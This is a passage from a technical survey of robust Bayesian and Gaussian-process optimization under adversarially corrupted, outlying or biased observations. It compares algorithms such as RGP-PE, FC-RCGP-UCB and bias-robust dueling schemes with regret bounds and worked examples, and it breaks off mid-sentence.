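The 2022 paper also considers a more obvious approach: approximating $f$ by a weighted sum of $D$ fixed functions and running a robust linear algorithm in $D$ dimensions. For the SE kernel, this works about as well as RGP-PE, because $D$ only has to grow like a power of $\log T$. For the Matérn kernel, it is always worse. For example, in two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, an approximation error of $1/\sqrt T$ gives a corruption term of $C\,T^{0.6}$, compared with $C\,T^{3/7} \approx C\,T^{0.43}$ for RGP-PE.

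### Tests on two problems with 100 candidate inputs

Bogunovic and colleagues compared RGP-PE with GP-UCB and RGP-UCB on the grid problem described earlier and on a robot task. In the robot task, an input specifies where the robot stands and how long it pushes an object, and the value is 5 minus the object's final distance from a target. Both problems have 100 candidate inputs. They tested the five attacks from the section on misleading a standard optimizer, with corruption budgets of 50 and 100, and ran ten trials of 50,000 rounds for each setting.

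RGP-PE withstood all five attacks on both problems when the attacks began in the first round, and it had a single input left by the end of its thirteenth epoch. The experimenters then delayed the attack until the algorithm had discarded its first input. In two trials of the robot task, with a budget of 100 and the top-5 attack, the last input left was slightly worse than the best. RGP-PE cannot correct such an error later, so assuming too small a budget is riskier with it than with RGP-UCB.

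RGP-UCB usually had lower cumulative regret than RGP-PE. Bogunovic and colleagues suspect that the analysis of RGP-UCB is loose, in which case a better proof might give it an additive bound too. Their other explanation is that the theoretical growth rates may be right but hide large constants or logarithmic factors.

The experiment's settings suggest further reasons. The problem is too small for the growth rates to favour RGP-PE. On the grid, $\gamma_T$ is about 300, so $\gamma_T^{3/2}$ is about 5,200, while $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ is about 3,900. The experimenters also replaced the theoretical minimum share $\psi$, about 0.001 here, with 0.5. This turns a plan of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over ten inputs into an epoch of 5,000 queries, with 500 at each input whether or not the input is promising, while RGP-UCB favours promising inputs from the start.

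The tested version of RGP-PE also had almost no protection built into its confidence bounds. It widened the multiplier by $0.1\,C/\sqrt u$ in an epoch of $u$ queries, which adds 0.16 to a base multiplier of 4 when $C=50$ and $u=1{,}000$. RGP-PE's success against these attacks is good evidence for repeated sampling on small finite problems, but it provides little evidence about the theorem's confidence bounds, which are far wider.

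### Hiding one peak among many

The 2020 paper showed only that corruption makes regret of order $C$ unavoidable. In *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Cai and Scarlett (2021) proved a stronger lower bound in which $C$ and $T$ appear together. Their adversary hides a peak by pushing every reading down to zero.

Suppose the domain is divided into $M$ cells and there are $M$ possible functions, each of which has a peak of height $\varepsilon$ in its own cell and is zero elsewhere. (Here $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the size of an input shift.) The readings have no noise.

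1. When a query lands on the peak, the adversary subtracts the function value, so the learner sees zero. This costs at most $\varepsilon$. Other queries cost nothing, because the true value is already zero.
2. A deterministic learner that sees only zeros follows one fixed sequence of queries, wherever the peak is. The average cell gets $T/M$ of these queries, so at least half of the cells get no more than $2T/M$.
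3. If the peak is in one of those cells, hiding it for all $T$ rounds costs at most $2T\varepsilon/M$. The adversary can afford this as long as $T\varepsilon\le CM/2$.
4. Every query outside the peak's cell has regret $\varepsilon$. For $M\ge4$ that is at least half of all queries, so the total regret is at least $T\varepsilon/2$.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ so that $T\varepsilon=CM/2$ gives a regret of at least $CM/4$. With $M=100$, $C=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, the peak has height 0.05. The learner makes at most 200 queries in the cell containing the peak, so the adversary's total corruption is at most 10 and the regret is at least 490. The functions that Cai and Scarlett use have small tails outside their cells, which changes only the constants.

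The norm bound $B$ decides how many peaks fit into the domain. Under the Matérn kernel, a peak of height $\varepsilon$ needs a radius of order $(\varepsilon/B)^{1/\nu}$, so $M$ is of order $(B/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}$. Substituting this into $T\varepsilon\approx CM$ for fixed $B$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon\approx(C/T)^{\nu/(\nu+d)}$, and hence regret of order

$$T\varepsilon\approx C^{\nu/(\nu+d)}\,T^{d/(\nu+d)}.$$

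Under the SE kernel, $M$ is only of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{d/2}$, and the bound is $C(\log T)^{d/2}$. Both results assume that $C$ is at least a constant and at most $T^a$ for some $a < 1$. The table omits constants and, except in the SE row, logarithmic factors.

| Kernel | RGP-UCB | RGP-PE | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $C\sqrt{dT}$ | $Cd^{3/2}$ | $Cd$ |
| SE | $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | $C(\log T)^{d/2}$ |
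| Matérn | $C\,T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ | $C\,T^{3d/(4\nu+2d)}$ | $C^{\nu/(\nu+d)}\,T^{d/(\nu+d)}$ |

Bogunovic and colleagues call their upper bound near-optimal for SE, in the sense that both it and the lower bound multiply $C$ by a power of $\log T$, but the powers are very different. In two dimensions, with $T=10{,}000$ and all constants set to 1, the lower bound multiplies $C$ by 9 and the upper bound by about 2,000.

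For the Matérn kernel, Cai and Scarlett rule out a bound that only adds $C$ to the uncorrupted regret, at least for deterministic algorithms. The next table shows the exponent of $T$ in the total regret for $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions. Its lower bound includes the regret that is unavoidable from noise alone. The column headed $C\gamma_T$ gives the exponent for RGP-PE with the tighter count of the budget.

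| Budget $C$ | Lower bound | RGP-PE with $C\gamma_T$ | RGP-PE as published | RGP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| $T^{0.2}$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $T^{0.4}$ | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | no guarantee |
| $T^{0.6}$ | 0.78 | 0.89 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Under the RGP-UCB bound, regret stays sublinear for corruption budgets up to about $T^{0.36}$, and under the published RGP-PE bound up to about $T^{0.57}$. For $T=10{,}000$ these powers are 27 and 193.

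Corruption begins to affect the order of the published RGP-PE bound at $C\approx T^{0.21}$, and the lower bound shows that it must do so by $T^{0.36}$. The $C\gamma_T$ version closes this gap, because its corruption term overtakes $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ at $C=\sqrt{T/\gamma_T}=T^{5/14}\approx T^{0.36}$. For larger budgets, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

### What randomization can save

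The lower bound covers deterministic algorithms, including GP-UCB, RGP-UCB and RGP-PE. Step 2 of the argument fails if the learner randomizes and the adversary must choose its corruption before the learner draws an input. The adversary would then have to subtract the peak in every round, whether or not the query landed there. In the numerical example, this would take a total corruption of 500 instead of 10. Randomizing does not help in this way against an adversary who sees the chosen input first, because some cells still get few queries on average and the adversary needs to corrupt only the queries that land on the peak.

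The value of randomization is known exactly for corrupted linear bandits, the special case of a linear kernel. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proved a lower bound of order $dC$ by using $d$ orthogonal options in place of the $M$ peaks. Its elimination algorithm, the model for RGP-PE, has a corruption term of $d^{3/2}C$. The weighted algorithm of He and colleagues reduced this term to $dC$, which matches the lower bound against an adversary who sees the choice.

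Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, settled it for the weaker adversary. Let $C_\infty$ be the sum over rounds of the largest corruption that the adversary prepares for any option, and let $C$ count only the corruption that the learner receives. Up to logarithms, the best possible regret is

$$d\sqrt T+\min\{dC,\ \sqrt d\,C_\infty\}.$$

A learner that knows the relevant budget can reach either term in the minimum. With $d=25$ and $C_\infty=100$, the second term is 500. If the adversary corrupts only the chosen options, so that $C$ is also 100, the first term is 2,500.

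Their algorithm also uses phased elimination, but in every round it draws an option at random from a fixed distribution. The distribution is a G-optimal design, chosen so that the estimate is about equally reliable for all remaining options. This means that $x^\top G^{-1}x\le d$ for every option $x$, where $G=\sum_a p(a)\,aa^\top$ and $p(a)$ is the probability of drawing option $a$. In an epoch of $m$ rounds, a reading of option $a$ enters the estimated value of $x$ with weight $x^\top G^{-1}a/m$.

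By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a single weight can be as large as $d/m$, so an adversary who sees the random draw can concentrate its budget on the observations with the largest weights and shift the estimate by $dC/m$. The average size of the weights under the draw is at most $\sqrt{x^\top G^{-1}x}/m \le \sqrt d/m$, which limits an adversary who chooses its corruptions before the draw to a shift of about $\sqrt d\,C_\infty/m$. Over the next epoch, which lasts on the order of $m$ rounds, these shifts add up to the two terms in the minimum.

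A fixed schedule with the same query counts lacks this advantage. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$, because the adversary can predict the next option and corrupt only that one.

Beyond linear rewards, *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T\,\text{dim}\,\ln N}+C\,\text{dim}$ for a known budget, even when the adversary sees the choice. Here $N$ is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, and dim is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values at earlier inputs never determine the value at the next one. For linear functions, dim is proportional to $d$ up to logarithmic factors, so the corruption term is again $dC$.

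### Rewards that change from round to round

In the related setting of *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki, 2026), the environment chooses a new function $f_t$ in every round, subject to the same norm bound $B$, rather than keeping one function fixed. Regret is measured against the single input with the highest total value over all rounds. The algorithm draws each query at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the input's estimated total, and reserves a small share of the draws for uncertain inputs. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal for the SE kernel and for Matérn kernels with $\nu>1$.

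Iwazaki treats corrupted rewards as a separate problem, and in general they are. A corruption can depend on the chosen input, and it need not be smooth. But one kind of corruption fits the model. Suppose that the adversary commits to a function $c_t$ before the draw, that $f+c_t$ always satisfies the norm bound, and that the readings have no other noise. Then $f_t=f+c_t$ is a legitimate sequence of changing functions. As the calculation in the first section showed, regret on the corrupted values differs from true regret by at most $2C$. The true expected regret is therefore at most of order

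$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C,$$

up to logarithms in the first term, and the learner does not need to know $C$. This does not contradict Cai and Scarlett, because the algorithm randomizes and the adversary commits first.

Changing rewards are much harder to handle when the adversary sees the learner's draw. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each reading by the probability of making that choice, so that rarely tried options count fully in the estimate. If the learner picks an option with probability 0.01, one unit of corruption on that option shifts its estimate by 100. An adversary who sees the draw can wait until the learner picks such an option before corrupting a reading.

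*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) solves this for linear rewards and a known budget. Its estimator directly limits the influence of each reading by giving every option a separate parameter, and these parameters can never decrease during the run. For $K$ options, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$ up to logarithms, so the corruption term is no larger than with fixed rewards. For a general continuous set of options, the bound is $d\sqrt T+dC$, compared with $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$ from Liu and colleagues. The method needs a grid whose size is exponential in $d$, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well.

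Some recent bounds contain $\sqrt C$ in place of $C$. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) study linear problems with finitely many options, where the best option beats the second best by a gap $\Delta$. Their regret bound grows like $\log T$ plus a corruption term proportional to $\sqrt C$, and they prove that $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$ is unavoidable for large enough $C$ and $T$. The square root is possible because they measure regret on the corrupted losses. Converting to true regret can add as much as $2C$. With $C=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$ is about 32, and the conversion can add up to 200.

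Even on corrupted losses, $\sqrt C$ regret is not achievable on all continuous sets. Zhao and Tan construct a two-dimensional set on which every algorithm has regret of order at least $C^{2/3}$ when $C\approx\sqrt T$. In this set, options close to the best one are worse by much less than their distance from it. A smooth function behaves the same way near an interior maximum, so the $\sqrt C$ results are unlikely to carry over to Gaussian-process optimization on a continuous domain.

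## Corruptions limited in number but not in size

A single falsified reading can use up any corruption budget if its error is large enough. In a standard GP, a false reading shifts the mean by its error times a factor, and Ezzerg and colleagues point out that this factor does not depend on any observed value. Unless the factor is zero, the adversary can move the mean any distance by making the error large enough.

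Suppose the learner has accurately measured the value of one input as 1. A second, unrelated input has the value 0, but the adversary adds 10,000 to its first reading. With $\lambda=1$ and a prior variance of 1, the posterior mean at the second input is $10{,}000/(n+1)$ after $n$ queries of it. The learner therefore keeps choosing that input for about 10,000 rounds and incurs a regret of 1 in each.

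None of the algorithms designed for a small corruption budget $C$ works in this setting. RGP-UCB would have to assume $C=10{,}000$, which makes its regret bound vacuous. RGP-PE can permanently discard the true maximizer. If it has 103 readings of that input in an epoch and the adversary lowers one of them by 1,000, the mean at that input drops by almost 10, and the algorithm eliminates it.

Ezzerg and colleagues limit the corruption count $T_c$, the number of rounds in which the corruption $c_t$ is nonzero. Each $c_t can be any number, or even infinite, and the adversary sees $x_t$ before choosing it. This model does not contain the earlier one, which limits the total size of the corruptions to a budget $C$, because many tiny errors can fit a small budget but produce a high count. The count better describes broken sensors and typing errors, which are rare but can be huge. It has no advantage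 when the size of an error is naturally limited, as with a preference label that can only flip.

### A Gaussian process that discounts distant readings

The new algorithms use a different rule for updating the GP. Under Gaussian noise, a reading far from the function is so improbable that Bayes' rule moves the function toward the reading. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced the Gaussian log-likelihood in this rule with a loss that gives each reading a weight $w_i$. The loss is quadratic in the function values, so the posterior is still Gaussian and has an exact formula:

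$$\mu_t^R(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+V_t)^{-1}(\tilde{\mathbf y}_t-\mathbf m_t),\qquad \sigma_t^R(x)^2=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+V_t)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

The diagonal matrix $V_t$ replaces $\lambda I$. Each entry $v_i=\lambda^2/(2w_i^2)$ is in effect the noise variance that the model assigns to reading $i$. The vector $\mathbf m_t$, with entries $\lambda\,\partial\log w_i^2/\partial y$, is a small correction. Altamirano and colleagues found that the robustness comes mainly from $V_t$.

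They measure how much a false reading changes the posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors with and without the falsification. This divergence grows with the square of the error for a standard GP, but stays bounded for the robust GP if $w^2$ falls at least as fast as $1/|y|$. A weight that depends only on the input cannot satisfy this condition, so assigning more noise to certain regions in advance is not enough.

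The weight given to each reading falls as soon as the reading differs from the prior mean, which can penalize uncorrupted data. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices crashed and recovered within minutes. Altamirano and colleagues fitted their robust GP to the Dow Jones index for that day, with the day's average as the prior mean. The crash barely affected the fit, as intended, but genuine prices from before 10 a.m. also received less weight because they were far from the average.

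Ezzerg and colleagues avoid this with a plateau. For a reference value $g(x)$, called the centre, a half-width $L$ and a scale $s$, the weight is

$$w(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\lambda/2} & \text{if } |y-g(x)|\le L,\\[4pt] \sqrt{\lambda/2}\,\Big(1+\dfrac{(|y-g(x)|-L)^2}{s^2}\Big)^{-1/2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the plateau $v_i=\lambda$ and the correction is zero, so the model treats the reading exactly as a standard GP would. Beyond it,

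$$v_i=\lambda\Big(1+\frac{(|y_i-g(x_i)|-L)^2}{s^2}\Big).$$

In the earlier example of 99 queries of one input, a reading wrong by 1,000 moved the mean by 10. With a centre of 0, $L=1.5$ and $s=\lambda=1$, a reading of 1,000 gets a noise variance of about a million and moves the mean by about 0.00001.

An adversary who knows the weights would report a value barely outside the plateau rather than 1,000. If we ignore the small correction, a reading $y>L$ pulls on the mean in proportion to $y/v$, which is largest at $y=\sqrt{L^2+s^2}$. Here that is 1.8, which has about the same effect as an ordinary reading of 1.65. The weighting removes the advantage of enormous errors but barely reduces the effect of plausible ones.

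### The fixed-centre algorithm

FC-RCGP-UCB (fixed-centre robust conjugate GP-UCB) sets $g(x)=0$ and chooses the plateau's half-width $L$ to cover every uncorrupted observation. If $k(x,x)\le1$, the function lies between $-B$ and $B$, so $L$ has to be $B$ plus a high-probability bound on the size of the noise. With $B=1$ and noise of at most 0.5, $L=1.5$.

The confidence bounds come from a comparison with a GP fitted only to the uncorrupted readings. This GP has mean $\mu_{\text{uc}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{uc}}$.

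1. Let $r_i$ be the difference between a false reading, after the correction, and $\mu_{\text{uc}}(x_i)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, adding the false readings shifts the mean at $x$ by at most $\sigma_{\text{uc}}(x)\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2/v_i}$.
2. For large errors $v_i$ grows like $r_i^2$, so each ratio $r_i^2/v_i$ is at most a constant $C_w^2$, whatever the adversary reports.
3. There are at most $T_c$ false readings, so the shift is at most $C_w\sqrt{T_c}\,\sigma_{\text{uc}}(x)$.

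In the running example, $C_w$ is about 3.6 if $\mu_{\text{uc}}$ stays within 1 of the centre. $C_w$ grows in proportion to $L$, so an extremely wide plateau would make the guarantee useless.

The learner cannot compute $\sigma_{\text{uc}}$, because it doesn't know which readings are honest. Ezzerg and colleagues prove that $\sigma_{\text{uc}}\le\Psi(T_c)\,\sigma^R$ with $\Psi(T_c)=\sqrt{1+T_c/\lambda+T_c^2/\lambda^2}$, so the algorithm queries the input that maximizes

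$$\mu^R_{t-1}(x)+\big(\beta_t+C_w\sqrt{T_c}\big)\,\Psi(T_c)\,\sigma^R_{t-1}(x).$$

With $\beta_t=3$, $T_c=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the allowance for false readings raises the multiplier from 3 to 14, and $\Psi$ raises it to about 150. With $\lambda=0.01$, $\Psi$ alone would be about 1,000.

### An adaptive centre and how to attack it

Zero is a poor reference value once the learner has data. For ordinary regression, *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* (Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues, 2025) recommends centring the weight on the model's prediction from past observations. An adversary could exploit this by moving the centre until uncorrupted readings fall outside the weight's plateau.

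Suppose the learner uses its current posterior mean as the centre, with $L=1.5$ and $s=\lambda=1$, and fixes each reading's weight when the reading arrives. At the true maximizer, where the value is 1, the adversary repeatedly reports a value at the lower edge of the plateau. The model gives each false reading full weight, which lowers the mean and the plateau with it. Ten such readings bring the centre to about $-3$. An honest reading of 1 is then 4 away from the centre and gets a noise variance of 7.4, so the learner needs about seven honest readings to gain the information of one full-weight reading. With the centre fixed at 0, the same attack could lower the mean to only $-1.4$, and honest readings would keep their full weight.

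A2-RCGP-UCB (anchor-adapt) runs two robust GPs on the same data to prevent this. The anchor model keeps its centre at zero. The adaptive model uses the anchor's posterior mean as its centre and chooses the queries. False readings can move the anchor's mean only by a limited amount, and the adaptive model's plateau is wide enough to allow for that. In the running example, the theoretical half-width of this plateau is about 150, for a function with values between $-1$ and 1. The version analysed in the appendix narrows the plateau where the anchor is more certain, but the half-width is still about 15 where the anchor's standard deviation is 0.1. An adaptive centre has little practical use with a plateau that wide, and the experiments used much narrower plateaus.

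### How many false readings the theorems allow

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are

$$\Psi(T_c)\big(1+\sqrt{T_c}\big)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T(\gamma_T+T_c)}\quad\text{and}\quad\big(1+T_c\Psi(T_c)^2\big)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T(\gamma_T+T_c)}$$

for the fixed-centre and the adaptive algorithm. Under the SE kernel, they grow like $T_c^2\sqrt T$ and $T_c^{7/2}\sqrt T$. Regret is therefore sublinear as long as $T_c$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$ or $T^{1/7}$ respectively. At $T=10{,}000$ these powers are 10 and about 4. For the Matérn kernel in two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, and a function with bounded RKHS norm, they fall to $T^{1/7}$ and $T^{1/14}$, or about 4 and 2.

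These figures describe only growth rates. In the running example with $T_c=10$ and $\gamma_T=5$, the fixed-centre bound at 10,000 rounds is about 165,000, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 20,000. If $T_c$ stayed at 10, the bound would become informative only after about 680,000 rounds.

With $T_c=0$, both algorithms have the same asymptotic regret as GP-UCB. Ezzerg and colleagues call this zero-cost robustness, but the theorem assumes that the learner has set $T_c$ to zero. A learner that allows for ten corrupted readings as a precaution uses the multiplier of 150 even if none are corrupted.

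The factor $\Psi$ is larger than necessary. Without it, the exponents would be 1/2 and 1/3, and Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from their proof. Part of it certainly does, because $T_c$ readings with a noise variance of at least $\lambda$ can reduce the variance at any input by a factor of at most $1+T_c/\lambda$, so $\sqrt{1+T_c/\lambda}$ can replace $\Psi$. This raises the exponents to 1/3 and 1/5 and, for ten readings, lowers the factor from 10.5 to 3.3.

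Clipping is a simpler method that gives a stronger guarantee under the same assumptions. If all honest readings lie between $-L$ and $L$, the learner can clip every reading to that range. This leaves honest readings unchanged and brings each false one within $2L$ of the honest value it replaced. The total corruption is then at most $2LT_c$, so the algorithms for a known total budget apply. For the SE kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, RGP-UCB with clipping has sublinear regret when the number of corruptions is up to almost $\sqrt T$, and RGP-PE with clipping when it is up to almost $T$. In the running example, the budget is 30, the RGP-UCB multiplier is 33, and the RGP-UCB bound becomes informative after about 22,000 rounds. These bounds do not reflect one advantage of the weighted GP, which almost ignores an extreme outlier, whereas clipping still counts it as a reading of $L$ or $-L$.

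### Three tests with five to seven false readings

Ezzerg and colleagues compared their algorithms with GP-UCB, a Student-t method and an outlier filter, using ten random seeds per problem. They set $T_c=T^{1/3}$, which is above the rate their theorems cover.

| Problem | Input dimension | Rounds | $T^{1/3}$ | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester function | 1 | 100 | 4.6 | Low near the maximum, high far from it |
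| Neural-network tuning on CIFAR-10 | 2 | 140 | 5.2 | $-2$ |
| Lunar Lander | 36 | 300 | 6.7 | $-1{,}000$ |

In a test on the Forrester function, a standard one-dimensional problem, the adversary knew where the maximum was and corrupted the earliest queries that were close enough to it or far enough from it. GP-UCB had the highest cumulative regret, while the adaptive algorithm kept its regret low. The outlier filter also did well, and it sometimes beat the adaptive algorithm when errors were extremely large, because it deletes an outlier completely. In a separate run of 30 rounds without corruption, both new algorithms had almost the same regret as GP-UCB.

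In the CIFAR-10 test, the algorithms chose the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier to maximize its accuracy, a number between 0 and 1. The adversary "crashed" the earliest training runs, regardless of their settings, and reported their accuracy as $-2$. GP-UCB then avoided good settings close to those of the crashed runs, while the robust GPs and the filter did not. An engineer would notice a crashed run and could leave it out, so this is an easy case for a robust method.

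In Lunar Lander, the algorithms had to land a simulated spacecraft by adjusting 36 parameters of a linear controller. No method had settled after 300 rounds. The robust GPs did better than GP-UCB, while the filter and the Student-t method did worse. Ezzerg and colleagues suggest that the filter discards many uncorrupted readings in high dimensions, because Gaussian vectors concentrate at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from their mean. This is at best a partial explanation, since the filter tests readings one at a time, and each is a single number whatever the dimension of the input.

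The tests used five to seven false readings at one horizon per problem, which cannot confirm a growth rate. The proven rate, $T^{1/4}$, would have allowed three or four, so the tests exceed it by only two or three readings. The tested algorithms also differ from the analysed ones. They estimate $T_c$ by counting the readings outside the plateau, which misses false readings with plausible values, and Ezzerg and colleagues report that setting $T_c=0$ worked well too. They also use $\sigma^R$ without the factor $\Psi$. The paper justifies this by stating that $\sigma^R$ is at least as large as the standard deviation from a subset of the data, but extra readings can only reduce a GP's variance, so $\sigma^R$ can be too small.

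The experiments did not test errors of unlimited size either. The code rescales the readings to mean 0 and variance 1, and a single outlier can badly distort both statistics. If one of 100 readings is a million and the other 99 lie between $-1$ and 1, rescaling compresses those 99 into an interval of length about 0.00002. Rescaling by the median and a quantile would avoid this.

Altamirano and colleagues tested the robust GP without a plateau on a larger share of outliers. They used four standard test functions and gave every evaluation a 20% chance of being an outlier. The robust GP had lower cumulative regret than a standard GP. A GP with Student-t noise did as well as the robust GP but took orders of magnitude longer to run.

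### Student-t models and outlier filters

The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so a model that assumes Student-t noise can treat a distant reading as noise and barely change its estimate of the function. The posterior then has no exact formula, so the learner has to approximate it, which accounts for the longer running times. The distribution is also symmetric, while an adversary's errors may not be. When Altamirano and colleagues turned 10% of the readings in a synthetic regression problem into low outliers, the mean absolute error was 1.14 for a standard GP, 1.06 with Student-t noise and 0.63 for their method. On a housing dataset with outliers in both directions, Student-t noise gave a lower error than their method, 0.30 against 0.51.

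*Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt, 2017) uses a Student-t model only to find outliers. This is the filter in the three tests above. After an initial delay of ten rounds, it runs every second round. It fits a GP with Student-t noise and sets aside the readings in the outer 5% tails of the predicted distribution. A standard GP fitted to the remaining readings chooses the next query. Removal is temporary, because later data may show that a reading was not corrupted. If the filter rejects more than half of the readings, the algorithm treats this as a failure of the filter and uses them all. *ODBO* (2022), a method for protein design, uses the same kind of temporary removal.

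In tests on random eight-dimensional functions with 10% and 20% outliers, the filter did about as well as an optimizer with clean data, and better than Student-t models that kept every reading. When tuning an image model, it beat standard Bayesian optimization even without added outliers, perhaps because short training runs produce outliers too. But the method has no regret bound, and the outliers in these tests were random, whereas an adversary could exploit the filter's weak point. If the filter wrongly rejects an uncorrupted reading, the optimizer is likely to query the same input again and may reject that reading too.

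Student-t processes put the heavy tails in the prior over functions. For fixed kernel parameters, the posterior mean is the same as a GP's, so one outlier can still move it arbitrarily far. *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (Suwandi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a regret bound for these processes to tails that shrink too slowly. The paper uses a distribution with tails heavier than Gaussian but thin enough to allow a bound. With 100 candidate inputs and $\delta=0.05$, its recommended setting raises the multiplier in round 100 from 5.9 to 10.6.

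In a test that tuned an antenna array with occasional large measurement errors, the method reached a signal quality of 8.0 decibels, against 7.3 for the best alternative and 7.0 for GP-UCB. However, it keeps the standard posterior mean, and its regret theorem assumes the predicted distribution is correct. It explores more after an outlier but does not limit the damage the outlier can do.

### Tempering and failed experiments

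*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) reduces the influence of all data equally by raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, this is the same as replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda/\alpha$. Tempering corrects an overconfident model, for example one with the wrong kernel, but does little against an outlier. In the example of 99 queries, $\alpha=0.1$ reduces the effect of an error of 1,000 from 10 to 9.2. The paper's regret bounds hold for a fixed $\alpha$. In practice, Li and Luo lower $\alpha$ when prediction errors exceed the model's predicted uncertainty, and a regret bound for that procedure is still an open problem.

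Visible failures pose a different problem from corrupted observations. A chemist whose synthesis fails gets no measurement but is not misled by a false one. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures* (Iwazaki, Tanabe and colleagues, 2025) studies failures that occur at random and gives the first algorithm with sublinear regret for them. Its second algorithm performs better in practice, but has such a guarantee only after a modification, with a slightly worse bound. *Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds* (Iwazaki, Takeno and colleagues, 2023) considers problems where evaluations always fail in an unknown part of the domain, so a failure shows the learner where not to search. Recording a failure as a very low value, as in the CIFAR-10 test, does not distinguish these two cases. A robust GP discounts the low value, which is right for a random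 crash but wrong for settings that crash every time.

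## Biases present in every observation

A sensor that reads 0.3 too low in every round corrupts all $T$ observations, by a total of $0.3T$, so it eventually exceeds any fixed budget $C$ or count $T_c$. In the earlier example with $T=10{,}000$, the RGP-UCB guarantee became vacuous at an average error of only 0.002 per reading. Yet this sensor does no harm, because it lowers the reading for every input equally and the best input still has the highest reading.

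### Comparing two inputs to cancel a shared bias

Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study readings of the form

$$y_t = f(x_t)+b_t+z_t,$$

where the adversary fixes the bias $b_t$ before the learner chooses $x_t$. The bias can depend on earlier queries and readings but not on the current input, so this adversary cannot single out good inputs as the budgeted adversary can. One of their examples is tuning a free-electron laser. The gas detector that measures the laser's signal needs a new amplification setting as the signal grows, and each change shifts all later readings. Another is a team of learners who each tune one coordinate of a sum $f_1(x^1)+\dots+f_d(x^d)$ without communicating. Each learner sees only the noisy total, so the other learners' choices act as a shared bias.

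No learner can recover $f$ from observations that all have unknown biases, since adding a constant to $f$ and subtracting it from every bias gives the same readings. Finding where $f$ is largest requires only the differences between its values, and Kirschner and Krause give two ways to estimate these differences.

The two-point scheme queries both inputs in random order and subtracts the second input's reading from the first's. Suppose input A is worth 1 and input B is worth 0.8, and the bias is $b_t=-0.3t$. Without noise, the first pair of rounds gives one of these results:

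| Order | Reading of A | Reading of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B first | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The average of the two differences is 0.2, the true gap. A learner who always queried B first would conclude that B is better. The 500th pair gives the same two differences, although the bias has reached $-300$ by then. If the order is random, the drift only adds an error of 0.3 in either direction to each difference, and averaging 100 pairs reduces the standard deviation of this error to 0.03.

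The one-point scheme uses a single query per comparison. The learner tosses a coin, queries $x^1$ or $x^2$ accordingly, and records

$$d_t = \begin{cases} 2y_t & \text{if it queried } x^1,\\ -2y_t & \text{if it queried } x^2.\end{cases}$$

The expected value is $(f(x^1)+b_t)-(f(x^2)+b_t)$, so the bias cancels again. The fluctuations now depend on the size of the bias, not on its change between rounds. In round 1,000 of the example, $d_t$ is either $-598$ or $598.4$. The average is still 0.2, but detecting it would take an unrealistic number of such readings.

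The two schemes therefore need different assumptions. The one-point scheme requires $|b_t|\le C_{\max}$ in every round. The two-point scheme allows the bias to grow without limit, but the biases within a pair must differ by at most $D_{\max}$, and the adversary must fix both before the learner chooses either query.

### From comparisons to a regret bound

The learner fits a GP to the measured differences. The covariance between $f(x^1)-f(x^2)$ and $f(x^3)-f(x^4)$ follows from the kernel:

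$$k(x^1,x^3)-k(x^1,x^4)-k(x^2,x^3)+k(x^2,x^4).$$

Comparisons have a price, because the learner must keep querying inputs that are probably worse. Kirschner and Krause limit this cost with information-directed sampling, a rule that weighs expected regret against information. In each round:

1. The learner finds the input $\hat x$ with the highest estimated value, and computes $\delta_t$, the largest regret of $\hat x$ that the confidence bounds still allow.
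2. For every rival $z$, it estimates the regret as $\hat\Delta(z)=\delta_t+\hat f(\hat x)-\hat f(z)$. It measures the information from comparing $z$ with $\hat x$ as $I(z)=\ln(1+v(z))$, where $v(z)$ is the posterior variance of $f(\hat x)-f(z)$.
3. It picks the rival $z$ and the probability $p$ that minimize
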